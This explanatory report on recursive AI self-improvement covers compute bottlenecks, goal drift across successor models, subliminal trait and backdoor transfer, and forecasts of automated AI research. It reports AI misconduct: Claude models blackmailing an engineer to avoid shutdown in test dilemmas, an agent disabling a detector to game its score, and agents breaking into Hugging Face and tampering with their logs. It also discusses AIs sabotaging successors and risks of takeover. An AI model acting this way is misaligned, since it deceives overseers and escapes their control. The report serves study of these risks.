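Neither estimate is reliable. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second specification is meant to measure the effect of changing that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI put 90% of its research and development compute into experiments in 2024 and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The error would not matter if it were the same every year, but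 nobody has shown that it was.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. In the formula with equal weights, this would limit research output to roughly 300 times its starting level. That would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an enormous speed-up.

### Later evidence and proposed experiments

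Fixed compute can stop an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an elasticity of exactly 1 and estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. Doubling AI labour alone then raises research effort by only 26%, because labour has a weight of one third:

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

This cuts the returns to research by two-thirds, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below the threshold of 1.

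Current agents may not be good enough for compute to limit them. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents carry out whole research projects, and had one agent repeat eight projects on much faster chips. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that the agent was limited by its weakness at designing experiments. A better agent could make more use of the same chips, and might then run short of them.

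Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They would also test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Only a few companies could run the largest tests, because each test needs as much compute as training a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute at random, with AI agents replacing some of the people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

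The survey would probably not reveal the elasticity, σ, because no manager can guess the effect of extra labour precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1, and 46% if it is 2. The differences become obvious only with ten or a hundred times the labour. A company could run an experiment of that size with AI agents, though it couldn't hire enough people for one.

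### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a compute bottleneck have often borrowed estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from other industries. A figure of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such estimates are a poor guide to AI. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, AI researchers can test ideas on small models, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

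Small tests can be productive. Andrej Karpathy, who now works at Anthropic, had an agent speed up the training of a small chatbot on eight chips. According to Hindustan Times, the training time fell within a week from just over two hours to 1 hour 39 minutes. Karpathy had missed the changes the agent made, though he called none of them particularly novel.

Some methods work only at scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have rejected it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. If that holds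 in general, small experiments will mostly produce the less valuable improvements.

AI can already choose some experiments better than human experts, as Jaffe and Sherburn found with TasteVal. Abundant AI labour could monitor every experiment and stop it once the answer was clear. It could also catch experiments that work perfectly but answer the wrong question, which one interviewee counted as a kind of bug. Another interviewee expected little from choosing experiments better, because many people are already good at it and random variation in the results limits what anyone can learn from them.

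More efficient code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. For each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Code that engineers have already optimised leaves less room for improvement, as AlphaEvolve's much smaller gains on Gemini's training code suggest. The chip's capacity also limits these gains, so a routine that already uses half of it can become at most twice as fast.

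A better algorithm may not allow more full-size experiments either. If it halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. But if the company uses the savings to train a more capable model, a full-size experiment uses as much compute as before. Forethought replies that the number of nearly full-size experiments the world could run fell significantly over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

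This is probably the best argument against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker against values such as 0.8, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for the shortage. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes the related point that compute for AI experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while research labour varied by only three or four. If the elasticity were very low, labour and compute could not both have stayed important while their ratio changed that much.

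Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. A bottleneck would then have little effect early in an explosion but a large one later. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that better software could do the work of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year, without new hardware. Such a wide range is reasonable, given how little anyone has measured.

### Chips, factories and power

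A company that runs short of compute can use AI to get more. AI can help design better chips, as AlphaEvolve already does at Google, help run the factories that make them, and earn money to buy more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop because each cycle includes physical production.

Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture, test and install. If AI cuts the design time to one month, the cycle shrinks from 36 months to 13, making it 2.8 times as fast. Even instant design would save only one more month. Chip research has historically had much higher returns than most estimates for software, so chip progress could accelerate too, but over years instead of months. Making far more chips may take longer still, because new factories, power stations and grid connections often take years to build.

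In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects these delays to add up and to get longer as projects get larger. Companies could keep increasing the compute for their biggest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their total compute. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, which Epoch AI expects to become harder to supply with compute anyway.

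Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, so a compute bottleneck would not halt research. Even with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research output would grow in proportion to compute. If one company's compute grew as fast as the world's, its research output would also grow about 3.3 times a year. That is much slower than an explosion driven by software alone, but fast compared with any other industry.

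Experiments get only part of this compute because customers use some of it. Helen Toner of the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology points out that more customer demand leaves less for research in the short term. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company that adds more agents to compensate for a shortage of compute may end up with less compute for the experiments those agents propose.

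The loop also depends on investors. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues say that outside investment pays for most of the companies' spending. The number of chips a better model brings in therefore depends largely on what investors expect from the next model, and Epoch AI argues that investors' uncertainty about returns rules out an all-out expansion. Another obstacle is local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

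A broader objection is that better software is not enough, because a self-improving system would also have to improve its own hardware and be tested in the real world. Software improvements alone could not sustain an explosion forever, because a chip can do only so many calculations a second, but the hardware objection is less convincing for the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Another gain of that size would greatly increase what existing data centres can do, even without better chips.

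Testing in the real world is harder to speed up. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where progress needs physical measurements that arrive slowly however much AI is available to analyse them. Mathematics and much of programming have no such delay, so an AI could improve at them for a long time without real-world testing. But some faults in a model appear only when people use it. If a fault takes three months to be noticed and a company builds a new version every week, about a dozen later versions may already have it.

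## Whether goals and safeguards carry over to the next version

An AI company can fix most faults in a model when it builds the next version. A fault in the model's goals is harder to fix if the model helps build that version, because the fault may affect the training data, the tests, and the decision about whether the results are good enough.

### Why a successor can have different aims

Developers shape a language model's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training, so the resulting model may pursue any goal that would have earned the same reward. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that learned a simple game in which it needed a key to open each chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but training always provided more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers tested the AI with twice as many keys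 as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. An AI that valued keys and one that valued chests would have behaved identically during training, so researchers could not have used training scores to tell them apart.

Each successor may again learn to value a strategy instead of the result it is meant to achieve. A successor usually starts from fresh weights, so its goals come from its own training. It is also supposed to find better strategies than its predecessor did, which gives it new strategies that it could mistake for the goal.

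Collecting too many keys is harmless, but the same kind of error is dangerous in a very capable system. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and very hard to achieve after someone switches the system off. An agent with a slightly wrong aim therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist correction, and greater ability makes it better at both. Some agents have already gone too far in pursuing tasks people gave them. During tests in 2026, several broke into outside organisations' systems.

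The speed of recursive self-improvement matters for catastrophic risk because it affects whether people can correct a wrong goal in time. If each version takes two years, people have time to notice the problem while the system is still weak enough to correct. If each takes a week, the system may already be able to prevent correction by the time anyone examines its goals closely.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

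One possible safeguard is to design an AI to build only successors it can prove are safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A property "tiles" if each version passes it on to the next. They found that even a perfectly logical AI has trouble proving that a successor is safe if the successor reasons the same way it does.

Call the first AI A and its successor B. Both act only after proving, in the same formal system T, that the action is safe. A reads B's code and confirms that B follows this rule, so A knows that T contains a safety proof for anything B does. A still has to conclude that B's actions really are safe. To do so it needs the principle

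if T proves P, then P is true

for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". A can't avoid this by checking B's proofs in advance, because B is supposed to think of things that A cannot foresee.

The principle looks harmless, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like T can prove it only for statements it can already prove without it. If T accepted the principle for every statement, it could prove anything at all. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

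L = "if T proves L, then P is true"

1. Imagine that T proves L. T can check proofs, so it also proves that it has proved L. Together, these give a proof of P.
2. T can follow this reasoning too, so it knows that if it proves L, it also proves P.
3. By the principle, if T proves P, then P is true. So T knows that if it proves L, then P is true.
4. That is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
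5. T can see that it has proved L, so by step 3 it concludes that P is true.

These steps work for any statement P. P could be "deleting all the backups is safe", and T would still prove it. So A can trust B's proofs in general only if A's own reasoning is worthless because it can prove anything.

### Attempts to get round it

A can prove that a weaker system is sound, so it could build a B that uses weaker mathematics. But each successor would have to be weaker than the one before, so the chain would eventually end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline but have strange side effects. In one of them, each system can trust the next without losing strength, but it also believes that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other.

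Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, replaces truth with assertibility, a weaker notion that a system can safely apply to its own reasoning. Self-modification remains difficult because an agent has to endorse every judgement its successor might ever make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting part of its code off limits. The hyperagent researchers similarly kept the evaluator out of their system's reach. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the logics most often used to model knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that remain consistent.

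Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents, which choose whatever they expect to work out best, would have no reason to modify themselves. The simplest proof assumes that success depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. It also assumes that the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, which no real agent could do.

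Their second proof lets the agent decide one situation at a time, but relies on the assumption that its decisions never work against each other. In their example, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red, and would earn more if it could rewrite itself to plan both choices together. Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say such theorems are far from giving practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this kind would only preserve the aims an agent started with, including bad ones.

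The main objection to all this work is that today's models do not act on proofs. A company can train a successor, test it and start using it without proving anything, so Löb's theorem will not stop recursive self-improvement. Proofs might not provide much safety anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, such as the chance that its memory is correct, so they are no more reliable than statistics.

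A more general problem is that somebody has to judge whether to trust a system more capable than they are. In Creighton's (2019) interview *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, the DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar said the goal is to let a parent system reason about the safety of a successor too capable for people to assess in advance. People then have to trust the parent's reasoning. Kumar did not think allowing only mild upgrades, such as more memory, would avoid the problem, since telling safe upgrades from unsafe ones would take almost the same understanding. A parent built on a language model would rely on tests and judgement, so it would sometimes be wrong.

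### Fifty handovers

Even rare mistakes matter when there are many successors. If each handover preserves the original aims with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that fifty in a row preserve them is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

| Each handover | All fifty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.9998 | 0.99 |

To be 99% sure that goals and safeguards survive a chain of 50 handovers from one model to the next, a company would need a method that fails only about once in 5,000 handovers. There have been far too few generations of models to confirm such a low failure rate by observation.

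The handovers are unlikely to be independent, so the chance that all fifty succeed could be higher or lower than 0.61. Suppose the 1% chance of failure reflects doubt about whether the training method works at all, and that if it works, it works every time. Then the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99. People can also repair mistakes between versions. If tests catch nine out of ten failures and the company corrects them before continuing, the failure rate falls to 0.1% per handover and the chance that all fifty succeed rises to 0.95.

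Some alignment researchers give reasons for optimism in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026. Jan Leike of Anthropic says safeguards can evolve incrementally along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety, argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. This argument assumes that progress stays smooth and that no new model gains a decisive advantage, but an intelligence explosion could make both assumptions false.

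The chance that every handover succeeds also falls if later handovers are harder. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 1% but grows by 5% with each handover, perhaps because each model is harder to test than the last. The fiftieth handover then has an 11% risk of failure, and the chance that all fifty succeed is about 12%. A model that has already drifted may also be worse at checking its successor. And if the company compares each model only with the one before it, fifty small changes can add up to a large one without any test failing.

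### Owls in lists of numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning, a term from Cloud and colleagues (2025), provide the clearest evidence that models can pass on traits unnoticed. In the set-up summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They remove anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on what remains. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats, although this training data contains only numbers.

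In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly for the teacher's habits to carry over. Cloud and colleagues helped explain why by proving that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move it further from the teacher overall. A student that learns to continue numbers the way its teacher does may therefore pick up the teacher's other habits too.

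In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a model with seven billion weights to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model learned from those answers, then wrote the lists for the next copy. The researchers ran three such chains.

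The first model in each chain named the owl every time. The next generation did so in 56% of answers, and the tenth did in 21%. The unmodified original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. If every handover had lost as much as the first, only about 0.3% of the tenth generation's answers would have named the owl, so the first loss was a poor predictor of the later ones. Ten generations were too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

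When the researchers removed the standing instruction that had preceded every conversation in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Their internal activity still showed part of the change that owl training had made to the first models. The researchers then took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model, and added it to the original's activity. The original began to name owls in 19% of answers, even without the standing instruction. A safety test that measures only behaviour could therefore pass a model that still carries a trait and might express it in other situations.

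Later experiments extend the effect beyond owls and numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new tasks, though its strength varied a great deal. In text summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while one for giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) can transfer too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that teaching a student one preference could also shift others. A check for a parent's known fault could therefore miss a related fault in its successor.

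These results don't establish that an AI company's next model would inherit a dangerous aim. The owl trait is harmless, and Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the first model's answers mostly passed the filter. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. Other researchers also found the effect only with methods of this kind, but they see that as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

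A successor with a new base model may be safer, though Vo and colleagues mention one study in which ordinary text carried a trait between different kinds of model. They also cite an experiment on seven traits that found little sign of them growing stronger over repeated rounds. In the few runs where a trait did grow stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer could notice.

### Does alignment training carry over?

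Companies train each new model to behave well rather than relying on it to inherit its predecessor's good conduct. The same training may not work equally well on a different model, and the resulting behavior may not hold in situations the training did not cover.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

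Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a *user* had a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of direct examples while using a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

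In another test, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone what the earlier training taught.

The direct examples improved scores on similar dilemmas but not on separate audits, so they made misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Judging a successor by its test scores can therefore be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training encouraged that. They have seen improvements in every Claude model they have released since Opus 4.5, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models become more capable.

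A released model trained on direct examples showed the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A company that automated its alignment training would need to know in advance which methods carry over to new situations.

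In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the starting model matters too. They trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them all the same alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. An AI that copied its own alignment training exactly could therefore still produce a successor with different values if the successor had learned different things beforehand.

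### Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

An AI that builds a more capable system faces the same uncertainty as people do about what the new system will aim for. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, concludes that many capable AIs would choose not to improve themselves. The argument assumes only that an AI acts as a system pursuing a goal would, not that it has feelings.

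An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting clips in a mould is quicker, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a failure by the first AI's standard and a rival for the metal. The first AI could not simply copy its real aim into the successor, because that aim is spread over billions of weights and nobody knows how to read it. Even an exact copy might be a competitor if each wanted to maximise the metal it bent itself.

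Salib then considers the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising that a successor might have other aims, and aligning a successor with itself. In three of the six possible orders, the AI recognises the danger before it can align a successor, so it has a reason to pause. Salib thinks the most likely order by far is recognition, then improvement, then alignment, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024 he therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

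AI systems that don't want a more capable successor may not be able to prevent one, as Salib acknowledges. People can keep making models more capable, or use narrow tools that have no aims to protect. In published experiments, agents post-trained other models because people gave them the task. Progress at Anthropic was speeding up in 2026, according to METR. This is not a fair test of the prediction that AI systems will resist self-improvement, because people still decided whether to build the next model. But as long as people make that decision, an AI's reluctance offers little protection.

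The pause might also be short. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib concedes that an AI slightly more capable than people might solve alignment before they do. It could then build successors that shared its own aims, whether or not those aims were good for people.

Better methods for reading a model's weights could have the same effect. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, estimated that roughly 90% of the signals he examined from individual neurons in one open model each had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but doesn't think it will soon make models fully understandable. Knowing what individual neurons do is also far from knowing a model's aims. If researchers learn to read those aims, people could check successors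 much better, but an AI would also lose its main reason to hesitate.

Salib also suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building more powerful ones, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a way humanity might avoid creating a superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' research is already out of their control, and they would have no way of knowing whether it would stop there.

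### Using the same methods for safety

Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and later co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, thinks self-improvement can make AI safer. He argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that an open-ended search can find failures people would not think to look for. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many kinds of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Developers can then train the model to resist them. If such tools improve as fast as the models do, each version could be inspected more thoroughly than the last.

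Clune also believes that the benefits, such as curing diseases, will probably outweigh the risks, and that someone will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. He has a financial interest in this view, although he has argued publicly for years that AI safety should be a priority. Even if the technology is inevitable, the pace of its development may not be, and a new company in the field could add to the pressure to go faster.

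Some evidence supports the argument about method. According to the German trade article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misconduct. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and kept those that worked, without continuous human direction. Scores improved on all ten benchmarks, and the trained models lost none of their general ability.

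But each improvement was measured on a benchmark for that kind of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training could raise such a score without improving conduct elsewhere, and a loop that keeps whatever raises the score could select that kind of training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent that was supposed to stop faked tool calls got a perfect score by disabling the detector. Automated safety research therefore needs tests that are not used in the search, and people or other systems have to keep producing new ones. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* shows that progress is possible on at least one of the problems above. Its method detected and blocked the hidden transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task.

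### When "better" changes

All these checks compare a new model with a standard. That standard could change too if, as Zittrain suggests in the Harvard Gazette interview, each AI refines the definition of "better" for the next.

Suppose the first standard gives equal weight to honesty and to completing tasks. Each new model proposes moving a tenth of honesty's remaining weight to task completion, perhaps because users seem to prefer it. The first change lowers honesty's weight from 50% to 45%, which might look reasonable. After ten changes, that weight is down to 17%. A model that often misled people could then score better than an honest one that completed slightly fewer tasks, and the company's records would show steady improvement.

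Measuring every version against the original standard would reveal this drift. But a fixed standard can become outdated, and models can learn to game it. It may also have been wrong from the start, in which case refining it would be an improvement. People can allow changes to the standard and still keep control if they approve each change themselves and compare it with the first standard as well as the latest. This would take time, and a company in a hurry might let the AI do it instead.

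Zittrain also points out that models communicate with each other, which can change how they behave. A company that tests a model alone before release might miss this, especially if future systems can change their own weights in response to what others tell them. He thinks there may be ways to reverse course after a mistake, but that people might not want to use them if it meant giving up a cheap and very capable AI.

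## Forecasts, warning signs and why experts disagree

Forecasters extend trends and rely heavily on judgement to estimate when AI research will be fully automated, because neither the growth equation nor the evidence on bottlenecks gives a date. People who know the field well reach very different conclusions.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for non-profits.

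Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. Seventeen interviewees described the same order of events, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects.

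Experts disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance.

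Of the 25 people, 20 worried about automated AI research and 16 saw technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 held both views. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't represent the whole field. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The difference between company and university researchers is also based on small groups, but the participants recognised it and offered explanations. Company researchers see progress first-hand and discuss self-improvement at work, but people who already believe in it are more likely to join these companies, which also want to impress investors. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university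 risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

### Forecasts with dates

The best-known forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Who | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Models build their successors without people | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
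| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | As likely as not by mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | An AI builds a better version of itself without people | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | The same coding milestone as Kokotajlo's | 60% likely by January 2030 |

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he saw a technological trend that would, if anything, accelerate. He said people have always had to supply the ideas for improving AI, and that a system able to generate such ideas itself would be new. Axios points out that the warning also suits Anthropic's brand as the responsible AI company.

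Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025. The group's coding milestone, an AI that can replace every programmer, could come well before full automation because such an AI might still need people to choose the experiments. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

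That update includes a simple version of the group's model. It assumes that the gain from AI in programming keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

The formula defines the gain as the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo estimates that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast in mid-2026, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in spring 2028.

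The answer depends heavily on how much AI helps now, which nobody has measured well. The next table keeps the target at 20. The lowest starting value is the upper end of what METR found in a newer study of developers, though METR thinks that study understates the gain. The highest starting value is what Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys.

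| Present speed-up | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The group also extrapolates from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

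In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in METR's time horizon, which doubles about every three months, and find that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) ("Researchers call for state oversight before a possible 'intelligence explosion'"), the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

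The trend could slow somewhat without changing this result. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. If horizons double every four months, they reach about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. If they double every seven months, as they did before 2024, they reach about 230 hours, or six weeks. At these horizons, models would still succeed only half the time, and the tasks measured are mostly software tasks.

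Chan and colleagues say that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", but they don't give a probability. They think an explosion is possible but far from certain. One obstacle they discuss is that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, so further gains will depend on generated data and automatic feedback. Another is that training runs can take three months or more. A company could keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much that would improve it.

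Paul Christiano made a more alarming forecast in three public lectures in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He expects AI to speed up AI research greatly within a year or two, and sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the real chance is much lower.

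Christiano's main argument is that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it. In his leading example, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Christiano says the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but by his own account the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over. He also says that no quantitative model or comparable past events support his figure, so it is a personal judgement.

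Many people at AI companies share at least part of this concern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter saying that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and calling on the US government to build the capacity to control its pace. The think-tank IFP examined their argument and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but said that the effect of automation on the speed of AI improvement was less well understood.

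### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its authors now estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace they predicted, depending on which measures they include. At 75% of that pace, their coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027. They think their chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. Their chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

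An earlier assessment had put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the blog Second Thoughts made a stronger criticism. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and that this speedup was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate. The authors say they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This explains some of the gap, but it also means the feedback loop was weaker than they had thought. A scenario can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion, if the scores rose for other reasons. METR later found that AI had probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, which narrows the gap for at least one company.

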